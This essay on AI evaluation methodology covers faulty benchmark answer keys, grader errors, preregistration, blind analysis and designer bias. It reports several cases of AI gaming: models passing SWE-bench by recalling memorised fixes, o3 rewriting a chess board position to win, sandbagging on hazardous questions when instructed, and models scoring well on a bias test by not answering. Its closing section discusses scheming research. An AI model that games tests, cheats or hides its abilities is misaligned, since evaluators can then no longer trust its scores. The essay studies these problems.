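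The makers probably added to the problem by keeping only questions that leading models had failed, because a model will almost always "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models answer 90% of the other questions correctly. The models will fail 95 of those and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys. About a third of the questions kept will then have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted. A designer who selects hard items this way should therefore check the keys after the selection.

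Repairing such a test takes a lot of work. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined expert reviews with repeated attempts by several models and cleared only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections and other experts chose the final version. This process repaired another 1,143 questions, and the remaining 689 stayed uncertain. Some of the repairs affected only the worked solution, which does not count toward a model's score. On questions where the wording or the answer had changed, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher than before, and on the whole test they gained roughly 7 to 10 points.

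### The danger of checking only the failures

Physics faculty and graduate researchers found much larger effects in a September 2026 audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know why models did badly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them useful at work. They matched each question to someone who worked in that subfield and separated model errors from wrong grades and faulty questions. In three benchmarks based on public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 "failures" examined were model errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections.

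These results show convincingly that most of the apparent failures were not caused by errors in the model's physics. The corrected scores are harder to interpret. On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong in every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. For Humanity's Last Exam, the old score corresponds to about 96 right answers out of 202 questions, and the new one to about 91 out of 116. The score rose because the test had become shorter. Any faulty questions on which the model's answer had been marked correct would have stayed in. There may not have been many, since a physicist's wrong formula is hard to match by accident, but on a multiple-choice test a model can match a wrong answer in the key by luck.

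*BioEVAL (2026)*, a bioengineering benchmark, used model results to choose questions for review. After 21 models had answered its 380 multiple-choice questions, researchers rechecked the 20 that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. Including questions that every model got right meant that the review could lower scores as well as raise them. However, the reviewers belonged to the same consortium as the question writers and may have known who wrote each question. The review also provides little evidence about the other 340 questions, so a team with enough time should add a random sample of those.

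### How expert screening fell short for SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests programming with real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of a problem and the project's code, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that fixes it. Automated tests that the model can't see then grade the patch. Some check that it hasn't broken features that already worked, and others check that it fixes the problem. The programmers who made the original fix wrote the second kind to check their own solution.

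As a result, some tests rejected good patches. One test required the exact wording of a warning, which the original programmers had chosen in a discussion that was not included in the model's input. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's designers tried to remove such items. They trained 93 software developers on examples, and three developers then rated each of 1,699 items for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The team removed every item in which at least one of the three reported a serious fault, 68.3% of the total, and selected 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%.

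The strict rule made sense because the team had plenty of items and wanted to keep only those unlikely to be faulty. But 68.3% is probably too high an estimate of the share of faulty items, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filtering was "likely to be overzealous".

Even so, many faulty items got through. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team confirmed any problem they found. The engineers judged 59.4% of the items to be seriously flawed. Some tests required a particular function name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

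That amounts to 82 faulty items, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 items the engineers did not review may include more. If no honest solution could pass those 82, a flawless programmer would score at most about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so little room was left to measure progress.

Models could also get past the faulty tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter from the project's later release notes, and GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter in its written reasoning. Every model OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 items but labels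 the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The 2024 developers may have missed so much because it is hard to tell from reading a test which correct solutions it will reject. The 2026 engineers knew where to look because they were reviewing items that a strong model kept failing. A team can get some of this benefit before the real run by trying its items on an older model and asking experts to examine the failed answers.

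### Grading a sample of answers by hand

A grader can mark right answers wrong even when the answer key is correct. In a physics question about the tension in a rope, the key was √6*P*/18 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's program compared how they were written and gave the model no credit. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the published score for GPT-5.6-Sol was 32.3% on 70 problems. When Ansari and colleagues graded its answers to 56 of these problems with their own reference solutions and a different grader, it scored 82.6%, before they had repaired any questions.

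To find such errors, an expert regrades a sample of answers without seeing the first grade or knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include both accepted and rejected answers. In the protocol test, an expert might regrade all 54 rejected answers and a random 54 of the 246 accepted ones. Running an empty answer through the grader can also reveal errors. A commenter on the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a 2025 paper which found that τ-bench, a test of AI agents, counted empty responses as successes. Reward hacking is harder to spot from the final answers alone, so the expert may need to read a record of the whole attempt.

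For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had experts check accepted answers on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The patches covered 95 problems in three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For the main comparison, they decided whether to accept or request changes to patches that had passed the automated tests.

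The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Without this comparison, METR would have blamed the models for rejections that came from strict or inconsistent reviewers. It therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which raised a raw rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others did not fix the problem or broke other code.

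METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. A human programmer would usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, while the models had one attempt. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models. The study does show that passing the tests was not the same as being acceptable to a maintainer, and that a buyer who took the score as a measure of acceptability would have expected too much.

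METR also looked for good patches that the tests had rejected, and found them for only 1 of 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but 27 is a small sample, and OpenAI had chosen problems that its model kept failing. The two studies suggest that the automated grader was too strict on some items and too lenient on others. These errors can partly cancel out in the total score, which makes them harder to notice.

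### How well AI models can find faulty items

In 2024, models were poor at finding faulty test questions. Gema and colleagues asked four models to find the errors that experts had marked in MMLU. Given passages from Wikipedia, Claude 3 Opus caught 83% of the faulty questions, but it raised so many false alarms that its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 42 out of 100.

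By 2026 OpenAI could use AI agents for much of an audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and models' failed attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own opinions before seeing the AI analysis, and classified 249 as broken.

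The agents were thus more cautious than the engineers, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. The agents were weakest at noticing tests that were too lenient, which they named as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This is strong evidence that a flag from such a system deserves attention, but much weaker evidence that the system finds most of the faults, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 445 tasks are broken. The team could have estimated this by having the engineers review a random 60 of them. If all 60 had been sound, the filter would probably have missed no more than about 22 broken tasks, or 5% of the 445.

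Models can also help by solving the items. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and passed the results to human experts, who made the final decision. On the questions the researchers later corrected, the models had often been confident in answers that the old key marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. A confident answer that contradicts the key is therefore worth an expert's review, especially if several models give the same one.

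But models can make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned it from the same sources. If a team changes the key whenever the models agree on a different answer, the test will gradually come to measure agreement with those models. For the protocol test, a sensible division of work is for models to attempt all 300 items and for technicians to solve every item where the models contradict the key. The technicians would also solve a random sample of the rest without seeing the models' answers.

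## Deciding in advance what results will mean

After experts have reviewed the design and checked the answer key, the team still has to decide what each possible score would show. It can do this by preregistering the evaluation, which means making a time-stamped record, before any results exist, of the claim, the main measure, the exclusions, the threshold and the conclusion it will draw from each possible outcome. The team can still change its mind afterwards, but readers can see that it did.

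### How extra analyses produce false findings

Suppose the company in the invented example has a new model that is exactly as good at finding errors as its old one. The team gives both models the 300 protocols, which cover five fields with 60 protocols each, and compares the models separately in each field. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing the new model to be better when it is not. The chance of at least one false finding is

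1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23

So the company has a 23% chance of being able to announce something like "our new model is better at checking cell culture protocols". Every calculation behind the announcement would be correct, and a reader who saw only that comparison would think the risk of a false finding was 5%. With 20 comparisons, the chance rises to 64%.

Different analyses of the same answers overlap, so five of them usually carry less risk than five separate comparisons, and never more than 25%. But a team has far more than five options. It can drop unclear items, leave out refusals, allow a second attempt or switch to another grader. A team that keeps fixing "problems" until the result looks right has in effect searched through these options, even if it didn't try them all or intend to search.

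A plan that names one main analysis removes most of this risk. If the team needs all five comparisons, it can require stronger evidence for each. With a 1% chance of a false finding in each comparison, the chance of at least one is 4.9%.

### Writing the plan

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases, and the evaluators complete the first three before collecting data. At the end of the third phase, they put their plan in a time-stamped repository. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains any departures from the plan. The table shows the first three phases filled in for the protocol test, after the team dropped its comparison with technicians in response to a design review.

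| PREP-Eval step | Invented entry for the protocol test |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Purpose of the project | A laboratory manager wants to know whether the model can make a first check of published protocols. A technician will still read every protocol. |
| 1.2 Technical objectives | Estimate the accuracy of one fixed version of the model, with a 95% interval no more than ten points wide. |
| 1.3 Resources, assumptions and risks | Two technicians are available for 30 hours each. The sales team hopes for a pass. If the model version changes during the run, the team will start again. |
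| 2.1 Possible methods | A published test, a trial in a working laboratory, or a new set of protocols. |
| 2.2 Chosen method and reasons | A new set, because the model may have seen published tests in training. Of the 300 protocols, 150 contain one planted error. |
| 2.3 Analysis | The main measure is the share of all 300 protocols answered correctly. The team will also report missed errors and false alarms, but these cannot change the verdict. |
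| 3.1 Project plan | Names, dates, one run with the attached prompt, and a report by a fixed date. |
| 3.2 Preregistration | The team registers everything above, but withholds the protocols and answer key so that they cannot leak into training data. |

One of Carro and colleagues' more unusual questions is whether expectations about the outcome could bias the design, and the entry about the sales team answers it. Carro and colleagues also warn against choosing a benchmark just because it is popular.

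The plan should be stricter than PREP-Eval about exclusions. Carro and colleagues let evaluators define or revise exclusions in the fifth phase, while exploring the data, as long as they document the changes. By then the evaluators may know which choice helps them. For example, if the model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly and the grading program cannot read 10 of its other replies, its score is 80% with those replies counted as wrong and 83% with them dropped.

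The team in the example could therefore write that it will rerun an unreadable reply once with the same settings and count a second failure as wrong. A refusal also counts as wrong, because a model that refuses is no use to the laboratory. The same rule could be misleading in a test of dangerous abilities, where a capable model that refused most questions would look harmless. The plan for the protocol test should also say that the team will remove an item only if two technicians who haven't seen the model's answer agree that it is faulty.

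Carro and colleagues deliberately don't cover how to turn results into a decision about using the model, so the team has to set its own rules. The rules below use the 80% threshold and the interval from Wilson's formula.

| Right answers out of 300 | What the team will conclude | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 254 or more | Accuracy on protocols of this kind is above 80% | The manager may use the model for first checks |
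| 227 to 253 | The test has not settled the question | The team writes more protocols or drops the claim |
| 226 or fewer | Accuracy is below 80% | The laboratory does not use the model |

Under these rules, the 246 right answers that the company announced as a pass would have been inconclusive, and the team could have predicted this before the run. A score of 82% rules out a true accuracy of 80% only if the test has at least about 1,540 protocols. With 300 protocols, a model whose true accuracy was 85% would reach 254 right answers only about 60% of the time, while one at 90% would almost always do so. Carro and colleagues answer the complaint that planning takes too much work by noting that discovering a shortage of data before the run wastes much less work than discovering it afterwards.

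The plan also has to identify the model precisely, since providers can change a model without changing its name. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a preregistered study of language models used as observers, includes a checklist for such cases and distinguishes between giving only a model's name, using a fixed version, and running a copy on one's own machines with recorded settings. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers wrote a program that compared the model's identifier with the planned one after every reply and stopped the run if the two differed. They also locked their pass criteria in a version-control system before collecting data, because criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword after a disappointing result.

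### Making late decisions without seeing the score

No plan covers every case. Suppose the prompt asked for one faulty step and 12 of the model's replies name two. Somebody has to decide whether to accept those replies, and anyone who knows that the model is eight answers short of a pass also knows that accepting all 12 would turn a fail into a pass.

In blind analysis, analysts make such decisions without seeing the real result. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended it to other sciences in *Blind Analysis* (2015), drawing on its use in particle physics and cosmology. A computer program disguises the data, for example by adding a secret number to the values or shuffling the labels. The analysts use the disguised data to find bugs and decide which data to exclude. When they are ready to publish whatever the result, they remove the disguise and make no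 further corrections.

When analysts are comparing two models, a colleague outside the analysis can rename the models A and B. When they are testing one model against a threshold, the colleague can give them several sets of grades, one real and the others randomly altered. The analysts then agree on a rule for the 12 odd replies without knowing whether the real score is above or below the threshold.

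Blind analysis takes little effort, but the team has to arrange it before the run, because most evaluation software displays the score as soon as it finishes. It works less well when analysts must read the answers, since they may recognise a model by its style, and it can't fix a test that measures the wrong ability.

### Reviewing the study before it has results

Researchers can combine expert review with preregistration in a registered report. A journal sends the study plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data, and the reviewers can ask for changes. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

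In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 ordinary articles but in only 44% of the 71 registered reports.

Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so this is good evidence that ordinary publishing hides many negative results. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from reviewing plans in advance, because researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often to check a questionable finding. Still, the rate of positive results was only about 50% among registered reports of original studies. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of honest analysis from those of the journal's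 promise to publish negative results.

The promise to publish may be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. Even if outside experts approve a company's plan, the company can withhold a disappointing result unless it has agreed to publish. The review itself is easy to add. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that grade essays, fixed its hypotheses, decision rules and exclusions, then amended them once in response to an independent design review. It did both before calculating any of the statistics that would test the hypotheses, and it listed all later departures from the plan.

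### A preregistered test of AI safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used preregistration and blinded scoring. Most safety benchmarks put questions directly to a model, but products often place the model inside a scaffold, which is software that adds reasoning steps or divides the work among several copies of the model. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and with three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 evaluations in total.

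Under the plan, an average difference of less than 2 percentage points in either direction would count as no practical difference. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The sample was so large that even this small drop was statistically significant, so someone choosing the standard afterwards could have claimed that all three scaffolds make models less safe. Under the registered standard, those two were equivalent to direct questioning. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It usually left the multiple-choice options out of the parts, so the models were no longer answering the same kind of question.

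The choice of scoring method mattered even more in some comparisons. If Gringras had used a keyword search instead of an AI judge to detect refusals, that choice would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The study also shows why a plan needs expert review. Gringras registered a set of items as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but later realised that the items did not test a safety property. Gringras then registered an addendum with a different benchmark and kept the original items as a comparison task. Readers can see this correction in the record, but a reviewer who knew the sycophancy research might have caught the mistake before registration.

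Preregistration did not remove another risk. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the evaluation software and was also one of the six models tested. Gringras found that the main result held without that model, but asked for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different one.

### Committing before the model exists

A plan is most convincing when it was written before anyone could have known the results. When a drug trial is registered, the patients haven't taken the drug yet. But anyone with access to a model can run an evaluation in an afternoon, pick the prompt that gives the best result, and then register that prompt as if they had chosen it in advance.

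*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol for studies that use language models to label data, where a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the labels support a hypothesis. The researcher develops the method on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the decisive test on the first qualifying model released after registration.

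The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI, and the researchers assumed that people had written them all. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories, although the second day had no fewer on average. The researchers tested 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

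Most of the manipulations failed on the next model, including 17 of 23 in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026 and tested Grok 4.20, which was released six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

However, the bar for success in the diary task, a score of 53%, was very low. A hundred coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable scores (24%) reached the bar. If success on one model had no connection with success on the next, about 76% of the manipulations would have failed on the next model anyway, close to the 73% that did. The result supports the central claim that searching for a lucky prompt gains a researcher almost nothing under the protocol, but it is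 weak evidence about prompts that push nearly every model toward the same answer, which could easily carry over to the next model. Thomas and colleagues found that the protection stayed high at stricter thresholds, though they had fewer manipulations to count.

Researchers who wait for a new model without committing to a method do not get the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 combinations. Committing adds only a modest delay, since a researcher starting on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

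Testing a model's successor doesn't answer a question about the model itself. But a company can use its previous model to settle the prompts, exclusions and grading, then register them before the new model finishes training. An outside evaluator can do the same before a release. Both should say what they will do if the new model needs a different prompt to perform at its best. Otherwise, the fixed plan may fail to elicit the new model's full abilities.

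### How common preregistration is

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute is one exception. Carro and colleagues cite its 2024 statement that it preregisters evaluations to speed up its work without lowering quality. No good count of preregistered evaluations exists, partly because evaluators can register plans privately.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected what evaluators had published about 635 benchmarks. Its reporting framework includes preregistration of a test's development and design, but leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, because publications often don't record such decisions. Published sources filled only 10.7% of the documentation fields for the median benchmark, so a reader can seldom find out how a benchmark's designers made ordinary choices,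 let alone when.

Shared standards for evaluation practice are also still new. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a project called Evals-Consensus published its first guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi process, a method of seeking agreement through repeated rounds of expert opinion. The project recommends that evaluators adopt common practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results.

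### Where plans cause trouble

In reply to the objection that a plan discourages exploration, Carro and colleagues say evaluators can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They accept that PREP-Eval is a poor fit for purely exploratory work, very short deadlines and routine tests with settled methods. When nobody yet understands an ability well enough to define it, a detailed plan would be mostly guesses. In that case, the team can explore on one set of items, then register a plan for a fresh set once it has a definite claim to test.

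Labeling tests as confirmatory (planned in advance to test a claim) or exploratory is useful only if the report includes everything the team tried. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) contains a good example, a table that labels every test in the project, including those that failed or found nothing. Without such a list, a team could register ten hypotheses and report only the one that worked.

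New models can also disrupt a plan. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results with any of the 11 combinations. They had a rule to discard a model if more than half of its answers were invalid. When no rule fits, the team can amend the plan, but the amendment is worth much more if it comes before the new results. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) planned its test of a second model in an amendment filed on 1 October 2026, before that model had made any predictions on the test data. The amendment disclosed that the first model's results on the same data had influenced three design choices, so readers can see that the second test was less independent than the first.

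Thresholds can go out of date even in a sound plan. A team might set one by comparing a model with technicians working alone, and then most technicians might start using AI. Or the highest achievable score may turn out to be lower than expected. If a company had required new safeguards once a model scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a model might never have reached that level, because OpenAI's later audit suggested that even a flawless programmer might score no more than 84%. Each threshold should have a review date. A team that changes a threshold should do so before testing the next model and report the older models' results against both the old and new values.

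Planning also takes time that a small team may not have. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, guidance for UK government evaluators, recommends detailed analysis plans so that evaluators don't change their criteria after seeing the results, but it also recommends matching the effort to deadlines and resources. For a minor test, a single page stating the main measure, exclusions and threshold would prevent most of the harm from making those choices afterward. There is little direct evidence on how much a longer protocol would add. Carro and colleagues developed PREP-Eval by applying it to six cases, five of which were studies that they or other researchers had already carried out. They did not measure whether it led to more accurate conclusions.

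The most serious difficulty is that readers often cannot see the plan. Developers have good reason to keep parts of it private, since a test of dangerous biology may contain hazardous details and published test items may end up in training data. But if the plan is private, people outside the company can't check whether a threshold was changed. OpenAI, for example, has used preregistered thresholds that it did not publish. A dishonest team could also register several private plans and reveal only the one that matched its results. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes plans public after a delay.

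Carro and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive plans with a secure third party or review board. A company can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, so an auditor who later receives the plan can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan is the original. The threshold and the exclusion rules are rarely dangerous to disclose, so the company can usually publish those in full. Preregistration does not remove the need for an independent interpreter, partly because someone still has to judge whether the team followed the plan and whether any departures were reasonable.

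## Why the designer should not be the only interpreter

Even with a registered plan, somebody has to decide whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug and how strongly to word the conclusion. The designer usually does this because they know the test best. That knowledge is useful, but the designer's position also makes some mistakes more likely, even when everyone involved is honest.

### How designers misread their own results

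A grader's expectations matter most when an answer is ambiguous. Suppose the team grades the protocol test by hand. The key lists step 6 as faulty, and the model writes that step 6 "may deserve a second look, although the protocol should work". A grader who thinks highly of the model will probably accept this reply, while a sceptical one will probably reject it. Ten such replies among 300 could change the score by more than three percentage points, and the grader might not notice they had made a choice.

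A designer's stake in the result can be a salary, a product launch, a reputation, or a sincere belief that AI is dangerous and that people ought to know. Designers who don't care how the model does still care about the test, because other researchers will use and cite it if it produces a striking finding.

Designers also know what each item was meant to test, which makes it harder for them to see what it actually tests. Suppose the script that planted the errors also deleted the full stop at the end of each altered step. A model could then find the faulty steps from the punctuation. The designer, reading the correct answers, would think the model had noticed a wrong temperature or a missing wash, because those are the mistakes the designer planted. Someone new to the protocols would be more likely to notice the missing full stops.

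Finally, people tend to stop looking for errors once the result looks right. If 20 of 100 evaluations have a bug that adds five points to the score and another 20 have a bug that subtracts five, the errors cancel out on average. But if the teams investigate only disappointing scores, they may fix every bug that lowers a score and none that raises one, which would leave the average score one point too high. Anthropic's staff stopped checking too early when their models got a perfect score on the BBQ bias test by not answering the questions.

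### What other fields have measured

The closest parallel to AI evaluation comes from forensic psychiatry. Clinicians use standard scoring schemes to estimate whether a prisoner or patient will become violent, and the people who designed these tools often publish studies of how well they work. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' studies of nine common tools with studies by other researchers. The comparison covered 30,165 people in 104 samples from 83 studies.

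They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool has a ratio of 1. The average was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers and 3.08 in independent ones. A tool that flags half of the people who don't later offend would flag about 75% of those who do if its ratio were 3.08, and about 86% if it were 6.22.

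A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but only 12 of the samples came from designers' studies. Three of the nine tools accounted for 37 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers', so the comparison is partly between different tools. When Singh and colleagues allowed for the type of offence and for the ethnic mix and average age of each sample, the difference became borderline significant (p = 0.08). The gap also appeared only when they grouped people rated as moderate risk with those rated as high risk; grouping them with low-risk people left no clear difference. The study is reasonable evidence that designers report better results, but weak evidence that they report results twice as good.

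Earlier reviews of the same question had disagreed. One group of researchers found higher accuracy in designers' studies of three tools. Designers of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence and found no difference, as did a master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools. The designers' reanalysis had merits, since it added unpublished studies and avoided counting the same people twice, but Singh and colleagues point out that it did not test its conclusion statistically.

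*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) makes a better-controlled comparison, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of education research. An early version covered roughly 170 studies of reading and maths, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Within the same programme, studies that the developer ran or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did, so differences in programme quality can't explain the gap. Similarly, across 300 randomised trials of programmes to stop people from reoffending, evaluators with a strong influence over the treatment reported larger effects than other evaluators.

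Much of this gap may come from selective publication rather than interpretation. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, whereas independent researchers usually have to give their funder a report whatever the outcome. If that is the main cause, an outsider who interprets the published studies will be misled too, and a promise to publish would help more than outside interpretation.

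Medical trials provide cleaner evidence about judgement itself. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which one set of assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and another set, judging the same kind of outcome, did not. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the others would typically have found a cut of about 49%.

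Misjudging a few patients was enough to produce this bias. The two sets of assessors still agreed on most cases, so a check of their agreement would have looked reassuring. The size of the bias is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 57%, and most of the outcomes required subjective judgement. The same bias can affect a person who decides whether a long answer is good enough, but not a program that checks whether a model chose option A or B.

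Analysts can also disagree widely when they have nothing to gain. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

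These differences mostly came from defensible choices of statistical method, and the teams' prior beliefs did not explain them. With so much room for choice, a designer who prefers one answer can often reach it without doing anything a colleague would call wrong. The experiment also shows the risk of relying on a single outsider, since another might have reached a different conclusion.

### Bias or better use of the tool

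Designers can reasonably reply that they get better results because they use their tools properly. They train the assessors, follow the manual and notice when something has gone wrong. Criminologists call this the "high-fidelity" view and the suspicion of bias the "cynical" view. In AI evaluation, the equivalent of fidelity is good elicitation. An independent evaluator who runs the protocol test with a length limit that cuts off the model's answers will get a score that is too low.

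Evidence from other fields doesn't settle the matter. Singh and colleagues found that neither assessors' training nor their agreement with each other explained the designers' advantage. But studies reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples, so this was a weak test.

A stronger test keeps the designer's expertise but removes the designer's control over the measurement. A US trial of the reading programme CRISS came close. According to the website Straight Talk on Evidence, researchers randomly assigned 38 schools with 2,338 pupils, the developer trained and supported the teachers who used the programme, and an established independent test measured reading comprehension. The researchers found no significant effect, although an earlier, smaller trial had looked promising. This result makes it less likely that good implementation explains developers' successes in general. However, the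 two trials differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

AI evaluators can separate the two explanations more easily, because they can save a model's answers and have several people judge them. In the invented comparison below, the designer and an outsider each run the protocol test on the same model. Each then judges both sets of answers without seeing the other's verdicts.

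| | Designer judges the answers | Outsider judges the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Designer ran the test | 82% | 76% |
| Outsider ran the test | 79% | 73% |

The score is three points higher when the designer runs the test, whoever judges the answers, and this could well be due to skill in elicitation. It is six points higher when the designer judges the answers. Better elicitation cannot explain those six points, because both judges scored the same answers. A blinded expert could review the disputed answers to find out who was right.

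Which score is more useful depends on the decision. A laboratory manager whose staff will use the model without the designer's help should rely on the outsider's run, even if fidelity explains its lower score. In a test of dangerous abilities, the designer's run may be the better guide, since a determined criminal could also learn to get the most out of the model.

Independence doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. In the 1970s, independent evaluators of an experiment in Kansas City concluded that extra police patrols had no effect on crime. But the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to reliably detect even a substantial effect, and a later trial at 110 high-crime locations found that extra patrols did have an effect. Outsiders can also have a motive to report that a popular programme doesn't work, since debunking it attracts attention.

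### Ape language and AI scheming

A prominent dispute about over-interpretation in AI concerns scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape researchers were often close to their animals and hoped for a historic discovery. They wrote down impressive moments, such as when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he documented the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange.

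Terrace had set up the project, so he was correcting his own mistake. Complete records and careful counting made the correction possible. An outsider could have reached the same conclusion from those records, perhaps sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and clear theories, and describing results in exaggerated language. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, found that the models did so, and warned evaluators about models that hide their abilities. The result could equally mean that models follow instructions. In another study, models played chess against a strong program, and the researchers' definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. The claim of cheating was sound for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the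 board position in 74% of its games.

These cases show how knowing a test's purpose can distort the interpretation of its results. If a researcher writes a story to find out whether a model will resist being shut down, any failure to shut down can look like resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model instructed to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

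They also argue that the researchers' motives could affect their conclusions. A small, close-knit group wrote most of the studies, and most AI safety researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI. These researchers may be too quick to accept an alarming score, while a company that wants to sell its model may have the opposite bias.

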